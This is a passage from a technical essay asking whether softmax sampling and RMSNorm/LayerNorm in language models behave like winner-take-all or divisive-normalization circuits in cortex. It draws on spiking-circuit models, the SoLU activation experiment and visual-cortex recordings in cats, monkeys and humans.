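It holds for the outcomes, though, and is weak evidence about the mechanism. Software can draw the token without a contest. Inverse transform sampling, which Huijben and colleagues describe as the most basic method, lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.7 falls in the stretch from 0.64 to 0.88, so it selects "a". A given token has the same chance of being chosen under all three methods, so no amount of generated text could show which one a model used.

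### Spiking circuits with softmax probabilities

Some neuroscientists have proposed that cortical circuits really do run such a race. The model in Nessler, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2013), *Bayesian Computation Emerges in Generic Cortical Microcircuits through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, consists of excitatory neurons that all receive the same inhibition $I$. Neuron $k$ fires at random at the rate $e^{u_k - I}$, where $u_k$ is the excitation it receives. When a spike occurs, the probability that it came from neuron $k$ is

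$$\frac{e^{u_k - I}}{\sum_j e^{u_j - I}} = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Each spike is therefore one sample from a softmax over the excitations. If the excitations are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the group fires about 31 times per second without inhibition and about 11 with inhibition $I = 1$. Either way, 64 percent of the spikes come from the neuron with the strongest excitation.

*Winner-Take-All as Basic Probabilistic Inference Unit of Neuronal Circuits* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) uses divisive inhibition equal to the sum of the neurons' exponentiated potentials. This keeps the total firing rate constant and makes each neuron's firing probability proportional to the softmax. A downstream circuit could recover the whole distribution by counting spikes for a few hundred milliseconds. A language model instead computes the probabilities explicitly, then chooses the token with a single draw.

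These models show that a soft winner-take-all circuit can compute a softmax, but much of the result is built into their assumptions. Both assume that firing depends exponentially on the potential, which Nessler and colleagues argue agrees with most experimental data. Yu and colleagues also assume that the inhibition equals the exact sum, without explaining how an inhibitory neuron would compute it.

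The cancellation of $I$ also complicates the comparison. Neuroscientists call the circuit winner-take-all because its neurons share inhibition, yet in the model of Nessler and colleagues this inhibition has no effect on which neuron wins. It controls how often the circuit produces a sample, and without it the neurons would still divide their spikes in the same proportions.

The circuit is still useful because a softmax can compute Bayesian inference. If $u_k$ is the log of cause $k$'s prior probability plus the log of the current input's probability given that cause, the softmax gives the probability of cause $k$ given the input. Nessler and colleagues showed that a circuit can learn such values without supervision. They drew images from four overlapping sources, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and fed them to four output neurons through 832 input neurons. Whenever an output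 neuron fired, its connections from recently active inputs strengthened and its other input connections weakened. After 500 seconds of simulated time, each output neuron fired almost only for its own source, and the neurons' excitability reflected how common the sources were.

A model of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain that help to select actions, contains the log of the softmax almost term for term. In *Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection* (Bogacz, Martin Moraud and colleagues, 2016), the activity $c_k$ of cortical neurons is the score of action $k$. The subthalamic nucleus computes the shared term $S = \log \sum_j e^{c_j}$. The output nuclei subtract each score from it, which leaves $S - c_k = -\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of action $k$. Since the output nuclei inhibit the thalamus, the most probable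 action receives the least inhibition. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the inhibition is 0.44, 1.44, 2.44 and 3.44.

The logarithm comes from a feedback loop. The subthalamic neurons respond exponentially to their net input, and a neighbouring nucleus, the external globus pallidus, sends them inhibition equal to $S - \log S$, where $S$ is their total activity. The total must then satisfy

$$S = \sum_k e^{c_k - S + \log S} = S e^{-S}\sum_k e^{c_k}$$

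and solving for $S$ gives $\log \sum_k e^{c_k}$. Earlier recordings had shown that subthalamic neurons respond exponentially up to about 135 spikes per second, so this part of the model has some support.

The model also has features that a language model's output lacks. An action starts only when its probability passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.9, none of the four options in the example would reach it, and the circuit would wait for more evidence. Meanwhile, the thalamus returns the log probabilities to the cortex, where they become the starting point for weighing the next piece of evidence.

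Direct evidence for the shared term is lacking. In *Conflict Detection in a Sequential Decision Task* (2022), Patai, Foltynie and colleagues looked for it in people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus for treatment. The patients watched a series of pictures of a mouse facing left or right, each correct 70 percent of the time, and chose when to guess which way the mouse would run. In the 13 patients whose data the team analysed, the strength of rhythms at 13 to 30 cycles per second varied with whether a picture matched the one before and with the evidence so far, but it did not follow the predicted normalization term. This was a fair test, but it doesn't refute the model, because such rhythms measure firing rates only indirectly and the group was small.

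### What the circuits do and the softmax doesn't

One objection is that the softmax never eliminates a candidate. This hardly matters with four tokens, but it can matter with a large vocabulary. In an extreme case, if 50,000 tokens each had a logit 10 below that of "Paris", each would be about 22,000 times less likely than "Paris", yet one of them would be drawn 69 percent of the time. Engineers often guard against this by keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens before the draw. The objection distinguishes the softmax only from hard winner-take-all circuits. In the model of Yu and colleagues, every neuron also keeps some chance of firing.

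The softmax gives each token a probability, and the sampling step that follows chooses one. At temperature zero the softmax is redundant, because it preserves the order of the logits and a program can take the highest one directly. The comparison with a winner-take-all circuit is therefore defensible only if it includes the sampling step.

A more serious difference is that the output softmax has no feedback to the units that produced the scores. After the draw selects "Paris", the logit of "a" is still 2, and the residual stream that produced it is unchanged. In the two-unit circuit with strong mutual inhibition, by contrast, the losing unit's activity falls to zero.

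A signal does return during training. Bridle gives the derivative of the training error with respect to each score, which is the candidate's probability, minus one if that candidate is correct. If the text continues with "a", the derivatives for the four tokens are 0.64, −0.76, 0.09 and 0.03. They sum to zero, so the upward push on the logit of "a" equals the combined downward push on the other three, most of which falls on "Paris". This is competition between tokens, and it shapes the weights of the whole network, but the finished model has no such signal while it generates text.

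The softmax also has no dynamics. Lynch, Musco and Parter (2016), in *Computational Tradeoffs in Biological Neural Networks*, require a winner-take-all network to reach a state in which only one output fires and to stay there for a long time. Their simplest fast network needs two inhibitory neurons. One fires whenever two or more outputs are active, which silences some of them at random, and the other fires whenever any output is active, which keeps the losing outputs silent. Each output also excites itself, so the winner can keep firing despite the inhibition. The expected settling time grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Other designs settle faster, such as the network in Wang and Slotine's *K-Winners-Take-All Computation with Neural Oscillators*, which takes at most two firing cycles. In that network, one global inhibitory neuron inhibits the others strongly at first and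 then gradually less. The neuron with the largest input fires first, and its spike restores the inhibition before any other can fire.

Persistence makes a circuit's response depend on its past. In the two-unit circuit with an inhibition strength of 1.5, once the first unit has won, the second stays silent until its input is more than one and a half times the first unit's. A softmax given the same inputs would favour the second unit as soon as its input was larger. *STDP Installs in Winner-Take-All Circuits an Online Approximation to Hidden Markov Model* describes a spiking model that depends on its past in another way, through added excitatory connections among the competing neurons, which let recent spikes affect which neuron fires next. In a language model, the softmax at each step retains nothing from the previous one, although the chosen token becomes part of the input text.

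### Comparing functions instead of circuits

A defender can reply that the claim was about what the two systems compute, and that these objections are about their wiring. Maass (2000) set a good precedent for this reply in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, where he modelled only the inputs and outputs of winner-take-all modules, even though he noted that real ones usually depend on connections within a layer.

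Maass proved that winner-take-all is a powerful computation. A hard winner-take-all module outputs 1 for the largest of its $n$ inputs and 0 for the rest. A feedforward circuit of threshold gates, simple model neurons that fire when a weighted sum is large enough, needs at least $n(n-1)/2 + n$ gates to do the same, because every pair of inputs needs a gate that compares just those two. That is 10 gates for four inputs and about 1.25 billion for 50,000. A module that marks the $k$ largest inputs can replace all the nonlinear parts of a two-layer threshold circuit, except on a negligible set of inputs. A single soft winner-take-all module, fed with positively weighted sums, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. At most about 15 percent of cortical neurons are inhibitory, and they mostly reach close neighbours, so Maass thought it important that unspecific local inhibition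 could be enough for general computation.

The theorem about hard modules applies to a language model that always picks the token with the highest logit, since that is the same function. The theorem about soft modules doesn't carry over as easily, because the output of Maass's soft module depends only on the rank of each input, not its size. One version returns (1, 0.5, 0, 0) for both (3, 2, 1, 0) and (300, 2, 1, 0), whereas the softmax would give nearly all the weight to the largest input in the second case. Wang and Slotine use "softmax" as another name for a rank-based operation of this kind, so the word may refer to different functions in different papers.

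The functional reply holds for a single choice from a fixed set of scores. A softmax followed by one random draw selects a token with exactly the probabilities that the circuit of Nessler and colleagues assigns to its next spike, so it is fair to call this a winner-take-all readout. But the reply fails for anything that happens after the choice, because a softmax at any temperature does not silence the losers, hold on to the winner or resist new input. These properties are part of what many winner-take-all circuits compute, not just details of wiring, and Lynch and colleagues include persistence in their definition.

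## Whether dividing by a shared total makes features compete

Researchers disagree about what a shared divisor does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* set normalization aside as a variable scaling, while Lian and Burkitt describe division by the population's response as competition. Both descriptions fit the same fraction. Grossberg (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, asks how neurons can stay sensitive to the relative sizes of their inputs when the total varies over several orders of magnitude, as the light from a scene does. If $I_i$ is the input to cell $i$, its relative size is

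$$\theta_i = \frac{I_i}{\sum_k I_k} = \frac{I_i}{I_i + \sum_{k \neq i} I_k}$$

Brightening the whole scene multiplies every input by the same number and leaves every $\theta_i$ unchanged. But raising a single input lowers the relative size of all the others, as the right-hand form shows. Grossberg concludes that each cell needs excitation from its own input and inhibition from the rest. Much of the dispute about LayerNorm and RMSNorm is over whether to consider scaling all the inputs together or raising just one.

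### What the division leaves alone

Before the learned gain is applied, RMSNorm keeps the ratios between components, and LayerNorm keeps their order. For the input (3, 2, 1, 0), the second output of RMSNorm is twice the third, and this would be true for any value of the first component. Every nonzero component stays nonzero under RMSNorm, so the operation is not winner-take-all.

Features are directions and need not line up with single components. RMSNorm also preserves the ratios between features along any set of perpendicular directions, because its divisor depends only on the vector's length. *SliceGPT* (2024), which describes a method for compressing language models, proves that rotating a vector, applying RMSNorm and rotating it back gives the same result as applying RMSNorm alone.

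The learned gain does change the ratios between components. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) examined channels, or components, that are unusually large across many tokens. In every model it tested, these channels first appeared at the first normalization, and the study traced them to the gain. But the gain isn't a form of competition, because it is fixed after training and favours the same components whatever else is active. It also can't undo the division because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the divisor differs from one vector to the next.

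The best argument for the rescaling view comes from the residual stream, which pre-norm models leave unnormalized. Suppose the stream holds (3, 2, 1, 0) and a layer adds 3 to the first component. The second component shrinks in the normalized copy, but it is still 2 in the stream. If a later layer cancels the first component, the second component's normalized value rises to 1.79, above its original 1.07. A neuron silenced by lateral inhibition has no separate, uninhibited copy of its activity.

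Pre-norm leaves a feature in the stream untouched only in the sense that it preserves the feature's size relative to whatever the layers write later. *FPTQuant* (2025), a method for running language models at lower numerical precision, also normalizes the stream itself and then multiplies everything the layers write afterwards by the same scale. The model still computes the same function, so the feature's absolute size means little.

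*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) extends the rescaling view to components that grow far larger than the rest. It argues that one component can grow very large without much changing what the next block computes, because that computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow in general, because increasing one component also changes the vector's direction. The conclusion holds only when the layer hardly uses the other components, or when one component is already so large that the others barely matter.

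### The derivative of RMSNorm

Calculus gives the exact effect of one component on another. Write $r$ for the root mean square of the input and $d$ for its width, so that $y_i = x_i / r$. Since $r^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2$, a small change in $x_j$ changes $r$ at the rate $x_j/(dr)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{r} - \frac{x_i x_j}{d\,r^3} = \frac{1}{r}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i y_j}{d}\right)$$

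where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025), a paper on image generation, writes out the same derivative component by component.

When $i$ and $j$ differ, only the second term remains. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are both positive, the derivative is negative, so raising $x_j$ lowers $y_i$ even though $x_i$ hasn't changed. If $x_i$ is negative, raising a positive $x_j$ moves $y_i$ up towards zero, which also reduces its magnitude. For (3, 2, 1, 0), the derivatives of the four outputs with respect to the first input are 0.19, −0.23, −0.11 and 0. The second output falls twice as fast as the third because it is twice as large, so their ratio stays the same.

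The suppression also depends on the size of the component that causes it. A component at zero has no effect on the others when it first begins to grow, and a component of ordinary size has very little effect in a wide network, because of the $d$ in the denominator. In a vector with 4,096 components of about the same size, each one affects another about 1/4,096 as much as it affects itself.

The squares of RMSNorm's outputs always add up to $d$, so one square can grow only if others shrink. Scaling up the whole input vector leaves the outputs unchanged. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) calls RMSNorm a "radial filter" because, to a first approximation, it removes changes along the input vector and passes on changes at right angles to it.

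One experiment seems to show that the $y_i y_j$ term hardly matters. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) measured the effective rank of untrained networks 256 units wide, roughly the number of independent directions in which a change to the input still reaches the output. This rank collapses in deep networks that normalize the stream itself. Everett then treated the divisor as a constant when taking derivatives, which deletes the term without changing the network's outputs. The rank still collapsed, and the deleted term accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the full rank.

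That is about one direction in 256, as expected, because the term removes exactly one direction at each normalization. But it removes the direction of the vector itself, to which the strongest features contribute most. In an untrained network no feature dominates, so the term has little to suppress. Everett's result is therefore good evidence of how many directions survive, but little evidence of how a dominant feature affects the rest.

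*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tries to represent a network as a graph of interacting features. LayerNorm's shared divisor complicates this because every input feature affects the divisor and the divisor affects every output feature, which fills the graph with connections. The paper therefore makes the variance a separate node, which takes input from all the features and then divides them. In this graph, LayerNorm looks much like a pool of inhibitory neurons, with no direct connection between any two features.

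### From suppression to selection

Raising the first entry of (3, 2, 1, 0) to 6 lowers the second output of RMSNorm from 1.07 to 0.62, even though the second input is still 2. If a unit in the feed-forward part receives this output and responds only to the amount above 0.8, its response falls from 0.27 to zero.

Switching the unit off takes both the normalization and the threshold. Without the threshold, the unit's response would only shrink, and without the normalization, a unit with a fixed threshold would respond to the second input exactly as before. Many models use smooth response functions instead of a sharp threshold, so the unit's response would fall below zero without switching off. With the common GELU function, for instance, it would go from 0.16 to −0.08.

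A threshold on a normalized value is a threshold on a feature's share of the vector's squared length. The second entry's share is $y_2^2/d$, so the threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a share of 0.64/4, or 16 percent. Raising the first entry cut the second entry's share from 29 to 10 percent. The shares of perpendicular features can't add up to more than 1, so at most six can exceed 16 percent at once, however wide the vector. If the threshold corresponds to a share of one half, at most one feature can exceed it.

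A threshold at half the total squared length is closer to majority rule than to winner-take-all. In (3, 2, 1, 0), the first entry has 64 percent of the squared length and passes alone. In (3.1, 3, 1, 0), it has 49 percent and nothing passes, whereas a circuit with strong mutual inhibition would settle on the largest entry. The threshold would also have to be high. In a vector with 4,096 components, it corresponds to a normalized value of about 45, while a typical component is near 1.

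LayerNorm can select among features even if the only threshold applied to its output is zero. Raising the first entry of (3, 2, 1, 0) to 6 lifts the mean above 2, so the second output falls from 0.45 to −0.11, and a unit that ignores negative values would drop it. This happens mostly in short vectors, because adding 3 to one component out of 4,096 raises the mean by less than 0.001.

### How much one feature costs the others

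The effect of removing a whole feature has a simple formula. If the feature holds a share $p$ of the squared length and is perpendicular to the others, removing it leaves a fraction $1-p$. The divisor shrinks by $\sqrt{1-p}$, and every remaining feature grows in the normalized copy by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}$$

| Share of the squared length | Increase in the other features on removal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
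| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 216% |

Features therefore compete negligibly through the divisor when many have similar strength, but severely when one dominates. With a hundred equal features, adding or removing one would probably change the others too little to push any of them across a threshold.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that in four large open-weight language models, a few fixed components stay far larger than the rest across most tokens. If one component in a vector of 2,048 were 100 times the size of each of the others, it would account for 83 percent of the squared length, and the others would be normalized to 41 percent of the size they would have without it. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same effect for models that generate video and shows that the other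 components shrink steadily as the large one grows.

Qiu and colleagues argue that models use persistently large components to set the divisor. In one of their models, the gain applied after the division was close to 1 for most components but as low as 0.004 for the persistently large one. That component enlarges the divisor, and the gain then nearly removes it from the output. They also trained a version with learned weights before the normalization, which act as pool weights. One weight reached 7.19, so its component contributed about 52 times as much to the divisor as it would have with a weight of 1, and its gain after the division was 0.06. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that acts on each component separately prevents components from influencing one another in this way.

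This is strong evidence that trained models use the shared divisor, but weaker evidence of competition between contents. The large components are nearly the same for every input, so their effect is closer to setting the overall scale than to "France" suppressing "Italy".

The formula also assumes perpendicular features, and real ones probably overlap. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, which forces some of the directions to overlap. If three perpendicular features have strengths 3, 2 and 1, removing the strongest raises both of the others by 67 percent. If the directions of the first two instead have a dot product of 0.5, while the third stays perpendicular to both, the squared length of their sum rises from 14 to 20, because overlapping features reinforce each other. Removing the strongest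 then leaves 5, so the third feature doubles. The second, measured along its own direction, gains only 14 percent, because part of its apparent strength came from the first.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives this kind of overlap as a likely reason that removing an attention head can shorten the final residual stream enough to amplify the remaining logits.

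When the two features have a dot product of −0.5, they partly cancel. The first reduces the second's strength, measured along the second's direction, from 2 to 0.5 before any division. This inhibition between a specific pair of features comes from the geometry of the stream alone, and the shared divisor cannot produce it.

### Many layers in sequence

Each pre-norm layer normalizes a fresh copy of the residual stream, so the divisions don't compound across layers. But a feature still shrinks in the normalized copy as later layers add other vectors to the stream. Everett shows that in an untrained pre-norm network, the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of depth, because each layer adds a vector of similar size in a nearly perpendicular direction. At that rate, a feature written only at layer 4 would be about a quarter as strong in the normalized copy at layer 64 as it was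 at layer 4.

In a post-norm model, the divisions compound. If each update makes up 20 percent of the squared length after it is added, each normalization multiplies everything older by 0.89, so after ten normalizations about a third of its original strength remains. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) points out that the derivative of RMSNorm also acts on the whole backward training signal in a post-norm model, while in a pre-norm model the part that runs along the residual stream bypasses it. Even in a post-norm model, two older features keep the same ratio to each other if no layer has rewritten them.

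Dividing by a shared total can make features compete when layers apply thresholds to the normalized values, because the thresholds affect what the layers write. For example, each layer of a pre-norm model could have one unit per feature, which adds to the feature the amount by which its normalized value exceeds 0.8. Starting from (3, 2, 1, 0), the first two features both grow for four layers, to 6.61 and 2.61. At the fifth layer, the second feature's normalized value has fallen to 0.73, so its unit adds nothing, while the first feature continues to grow. If the units read the stream without normalization, all three active features would exceed 0.8 and keep growing.

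So a stack of ordinary layers can act like a winner-take-all circuit, with successive layers in place of time steps and the divisor providing the inhibition. This is a constructed example, and a trained model need not have such weights. The second feature, which loses, is still stronger in the stream than when it started, and a later unit with a lower threshold could respond to it.

### An activation function built for inhibition

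In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to build competition into the feed-forward layers deliberately. They wanted neurons that each stood for one understandable feature, and they hoped that inhibition between neurons would discourage features from spreading over many of them. Their activation function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

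It turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so large values suppress small ones. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but reduces (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it removed this penalty, because LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input, so the softmax's denominator cancels. The combination gives the same result as LayerNorm applied to $x_i e^{x_i}$, where each neuron's value before normalization depends only on its own input. The denominator, the part of SoLU that looks most like inhibition, therefore had no effect on what the model computed. The exponential separated large values from small ones by stretching the ratio of 4 to 1 in the example to about 80 to 1.

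Elhage and colleagues suspected that the LayerNorm also let through features that SoLU had made small. This is possible because SoLU reduces (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5) to about (0.31, 0.09, 0.31, 0.09), but LayerNorm turns this into (1, −1, 1, −1), the same output it returns for the much stronger (4, 1, 4, 1). To check for such features, one author sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, and the author knew which examples were which.

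SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, by the team's own measure. In models of up to 40 layers, evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from found a plausible meaning for about 60 percent of neurons with SoLU and 35 percent without it. In the 64-layer model, the gap was smaller, at 42 percent versus 33 percent. The team later became more pessimistic about this measure because it was based only on the text that activated a neuron most strongly.

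The team proposed that the hidden features have a large effect only when no strong neuron is active. This fits the share formula well, since a shared divisor amplifies weak values when they are alone and keeps them small beside a strong one. LayerNorm, which undid the designed inhibition, would then have introduced another, milder kind.

### Rescaling, suppression and exclusion

"Competition" is too loose a word here, so the table distinguishes three meanings. Its example is RMSNorm applied to (3, 2, 1, 0) when the first entry rises from 3 to 6.

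| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | A set of features changes by one common factor | The second and third outputs both fall by 42% |
| Suppression | A feature's output weakens because another's input grew, while its own input stayed the same | The second output falls from 1.07 to 0.62 |
| Exclusion | A feature that would otherwise have an effect has none, because of another feature | The unit with a threshold of 0.8 falls from 0.27 to 0 |

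RMSNorm both rescales features and suppresses them, because its scaling factor depends on the features themselves. Multiplying by a fixed number would rescale them without suppressing any. This settles much of the dispute, since normalization does preserve ratios, and Lian and Burkitt are also right if by competition they mean suppression. At any temperature above zero, the output softmax also suppresses tokens without excluding any.

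Winner-take-all circuits also exclude the losing features, which normalization can't do without a threshold or some other selective step. When a feed-forward unit supplies the threshold, the exclusion affects only that unit.

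## When normalization in cortex averages and when it picks a winner

The cortical equation raises each driving input to the power $n$ before dividing, a selective step that RMSNorm lacks. A larger exponent makes the output less like an average and more like a choice of the strongest input. If two neurons with drives of 3 and 2 share one pool and $\sigma$ is 0, the stronger neuron's share of the total response is $3^n/(3^n + 2^n)$.

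| Exponent $n$ | Drive of 3 | Drive of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 8 | 96% | 4% |

For drives of 3 and 2, the ratio of the two responses is $(3/2)^n$, whatever $\sigma$ is and whatever else is in the pool. No finite exponent gives strict winner-take-all. With drives of 3 and 2.9, even an exponent of 8 gives a split of 57/43. Measured exponents are much lower. Louie and Glimcher give fitted values between 1.0 and 3.5 for single neurons in the primary visual cortex, with an average of 2. Over that range, the split for drives of 3 and 2 runs from 60/40 to 81/19.

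RMSNorm corresponds to an exponent of 1 because its numerator is the input itself, and it squares the inputs only in the shared divisor. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, but its numerator also has an exponent of 1.

### Two gratings at once

The exponent alone doesn't determine whether normalization averages or picks a winner, because the same neurons can combine the two stimuli in one pair and nearly ignore one of the stimuli in another. For *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex* (2009), Busse, Wade and Carandini recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized cats with a grid of 100 electrodes. They showed the cats gratings at contrasts from 6 to 100 percent, either alone or overlaid in pairs called plaids. A single grating produces one peak of activity, at the sites that prefer its orientation. They described the response to a plaid as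 a weighted sum of the responses to its two gratings. A grating's weight is 1 if it contributes as much as it did alone and 0 if it contributes nothing.

In one experiment, two gratings at 12 percent contrast each had a weight of 0.77, and the activity had two clear peaks. Raising the contrast of one grating to 50 percent increased its weight to 0.92 and reduced the other's to 0.02, even though the 12 percent grating had produced a large response when shown alone.

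The same shift appeared across nine experiments. Equal weights fitted the responses well when the contrasts were similar (a fit quality of 93.8 percent) and poorly otherwise (81.7 percent). Weights that ignored the fainter grating did the reverse, with 72.8 and 91.9 percent. A single normalization model, with the same parameters throughout, reached 91.5 and 91.7 percent. It needed five parameters for each experiment, while freely fitted weights needed 21. The model is

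$$R = r_{\max}\,\frac{c_1^n G_1 + c_2^n G_2}{c_{50}^n + \left(\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2}\right)^n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the contrasts, $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the peaks that the two gratings produce, and $c_{50}$ plays the part of $\sigma$. The median fit had $n = 1.5$ and $c_{50}$ at about 13 percent.

With $n = 1$ and $c_{50} = 0$, this equation is RMSNorm applied to two perpendicular features, apart from a fixed factor. One can therefore calculate how RMSNorm would have scored in the cat experiment. A grating's weight is its contribution to the plaid divided by its response alone, which works out as

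$$w_1 = \frac{c_{50}^n + c_1^n}{c_{50}^n + \left(\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2}\right)^n}$$

| Contrasts of the two gratings | Weights with the cats' median values | Weights with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 12% | 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 12% and 50% | 0.21 and 0.96 | 0.23 and 0.97 |
| 6% and 100% | 0.06 and 1.00 | 0.06 and 1.00 |

By this measure, RMSNorm shifts from summation towards winner-take-all almost exactly as the cat model does. Its lower exponent weakens the shift, but its lack of a constant strengthens it by nearly the same amount. With the cat model's constant and an exponent of 1, the 12 percent grating would keep a weight of 0.39 when shown with the 50 percent grating.

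Busse and colleagues attribute the winner-take-all regime to an exponent above 1, but the table suggests that the divisor accounts for much of the effect. A faint grating shown alone evokes a response that is large for its contrast because the divisor is small. Adding a strong grating enlarges the divisor and reduces that response. In the previous section's terms, this is severe suppression but not exclusion. The exponent has more effect on the relative heights of the two peaks within a plaid. At contrasts of 12 and 50 percent, the lower peak is 12 percent as high as the other in the cat model and 24 percent as high under RMSNorm. The measured weight of 0.02 is more extreme than either column predicts, so individual experiments can come closer to exclusion than the median values imply.

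Suppression of this size can still change what later areas respond to. The team simulated the response of a neuron in the middle temporal area (MT), which analyses motion, to a plaid made of two drifting gratings. When the gratings had equal contrast, the neuron responded to the whole plaid's direction of motion. When their contrasts were 25 and 75 percent, its tuning shifted towards the direction of the stronger grating, mostly because of normalization in the earlier area.

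### Faces, bodies and houses

Unequal weights in the normalization pool can also produce a winner-take-all response, even without a high exponent. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from a face patch, a small region of the monkey's object-recognition cortex where about 90 percent of cells prefer faces. Earlier studies had sampled cells at random from object-recognition cortex and mostly found that the response to two objects was the average of the responses to each one alone.

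Three monkeys kept their eyes on a central spot while a face and another object appeared together for a quarter of a second. The researchers split a fixed amount of contrast energy (contrast squared) between the two images in five different proportions. For each of 134 neurons, they calculated a face weight, which is 1 if the neuron responds to the pair as it would to the face alone, 0 if it responds as it would to the object alone, and 0.5 if it averages the two responses. The table gives the median weights.

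| Position of the face | Face has 10% of the energy | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite side from the recorded hemisphere | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Same side as the recorded hemisphere | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Above the central spot | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Below the central spot | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The face dominated the response in three of the four positions, even when it was faint. In the fourth, with the face on the same side as the recorded hemisphere, the neurons' response was an average of the responses to each stimulus, weighted by contrast. When two faces were shown side by side, neurons kept 96 percent of their tuning to the face opposite the recorded hemisphere and lost practically all their tuning to the other one. When one face was above the other, tuning to each fell to about half, as averaging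 predicts.

Bao and Tsao explain all of this with one normalization equation. Because most cells in the patch prefer faces, a face adds far more to the divisor than an object does. Suppose a face drives one cell with a strength of 60 and adds 20 to its divisor, while an object drives it with a strength of 1 and adds 1. With $\sigma$ at 0, the cell's response is 3 to the face alone and 1 to the object alone. Its response to both is 61/21, or 2.9, which is an average of the two responses with a weight of 0.95 on the face. The face's weight is this high because the face contributes 20 of the 21 units in the divisor.

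If the face and the object add equally to the divisor at equal contrast, the same equation gives face weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, fairly close to the second row of the table. The researchers also estimated the pool weights independently, from the local electrical signal that reflects activity in thousands of nearby neurons. With those weights, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the average responses.

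Attention probably does not explain these results, even though faces attract it. With two faces side by side, the winning face depended on which hemisphere the electrode was in, and a monkey's attention could hardly favour both faces at once. In recordings from 22 neurons in a body patch, a body on the opposite side won against a face, which also suggests that attention to faces is not the explanation. One image can therefore have different winners in different patches, which a single divisor for the whole vector could not produce.

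In *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex*, Doostani, Hossein-Zadeh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of attention. They scanned 19 people viewing semi-transparent pictures of bodies and houses, alone or superimposed. Participants either watched for repeats of one category or ignored the pictures and watched the colour of a central point. Superimposing the pictures kept people from selecting one by its location.

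The team compared three models in five visual areas, fitting each to half of the data and testing it on the other half. Two of them make a useful contrast. If $P$ is the attended picture, $N$ the ignored one and $\beta$ the strength of attention, they predict

$$\text{weighted average:}\;\; \frac{\beta R_P + R_N}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{normalization:}\;\; \frac{\beta L_P + L_N}{\beta + 1 + \sigma}$$

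where $R$ is a measured response to a picture alone and $L$ is the excitation it causes. With values of 3 and 1 and $\sigma$ at 0, both models predict 2 if attention is elsewhere ($\beta = 1$). If attention triples the weight of the stronger picture, the first predicts 5 and the second 2.5. The normalization model fitted significantly better than the weighted average (p < 0.0001) and than a weighted sum (p < 0.02).

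This is good evidence that attention acts on the divisor as well as the numerator, but it isn't evidence against averaging. When $\beta$ exceeds 1, the losing model's weights add up to more than 1, so it is not a true average. The normalization model is a true average when $\sigma$ is 0, here with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Attention can bring such an average close to selecting one stimulus. In a body-selective area, an attended body produced a similar response whether or not an ignored house was superimposed on it.

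Averaging over trials can also hide a neuron's switching between two firing rates. A neuron that fires at 30 spikes per second on half of the trials and 10 on the rest has the same mean rate as one that always fires at 20. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* found that most cells in the monkey's area MT responded mainly to one of two stimuli at a time. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* found a fluctuating mixture of this kind in 33 percent of units in the primary visual cortex when two gratings were next to each other, but in only 2 percent when they overlapped. Switching therefore probably doesn't explain the sums that Busse and colleagues found for overlapping gratings, but it may explain some reported averages for separate objects. The normalization equation gives one fixed rate for a steady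 input, so something else has to cause the switching.

### Competition for awareness

Perception also alternates in binocular rivalry, when each eye sees a different image, such as left-leaning stripes in one eye and right-leaning stripes in the other. The person sees first one image and then the other, although neither changes. Whichever image is visible suppresses the other.

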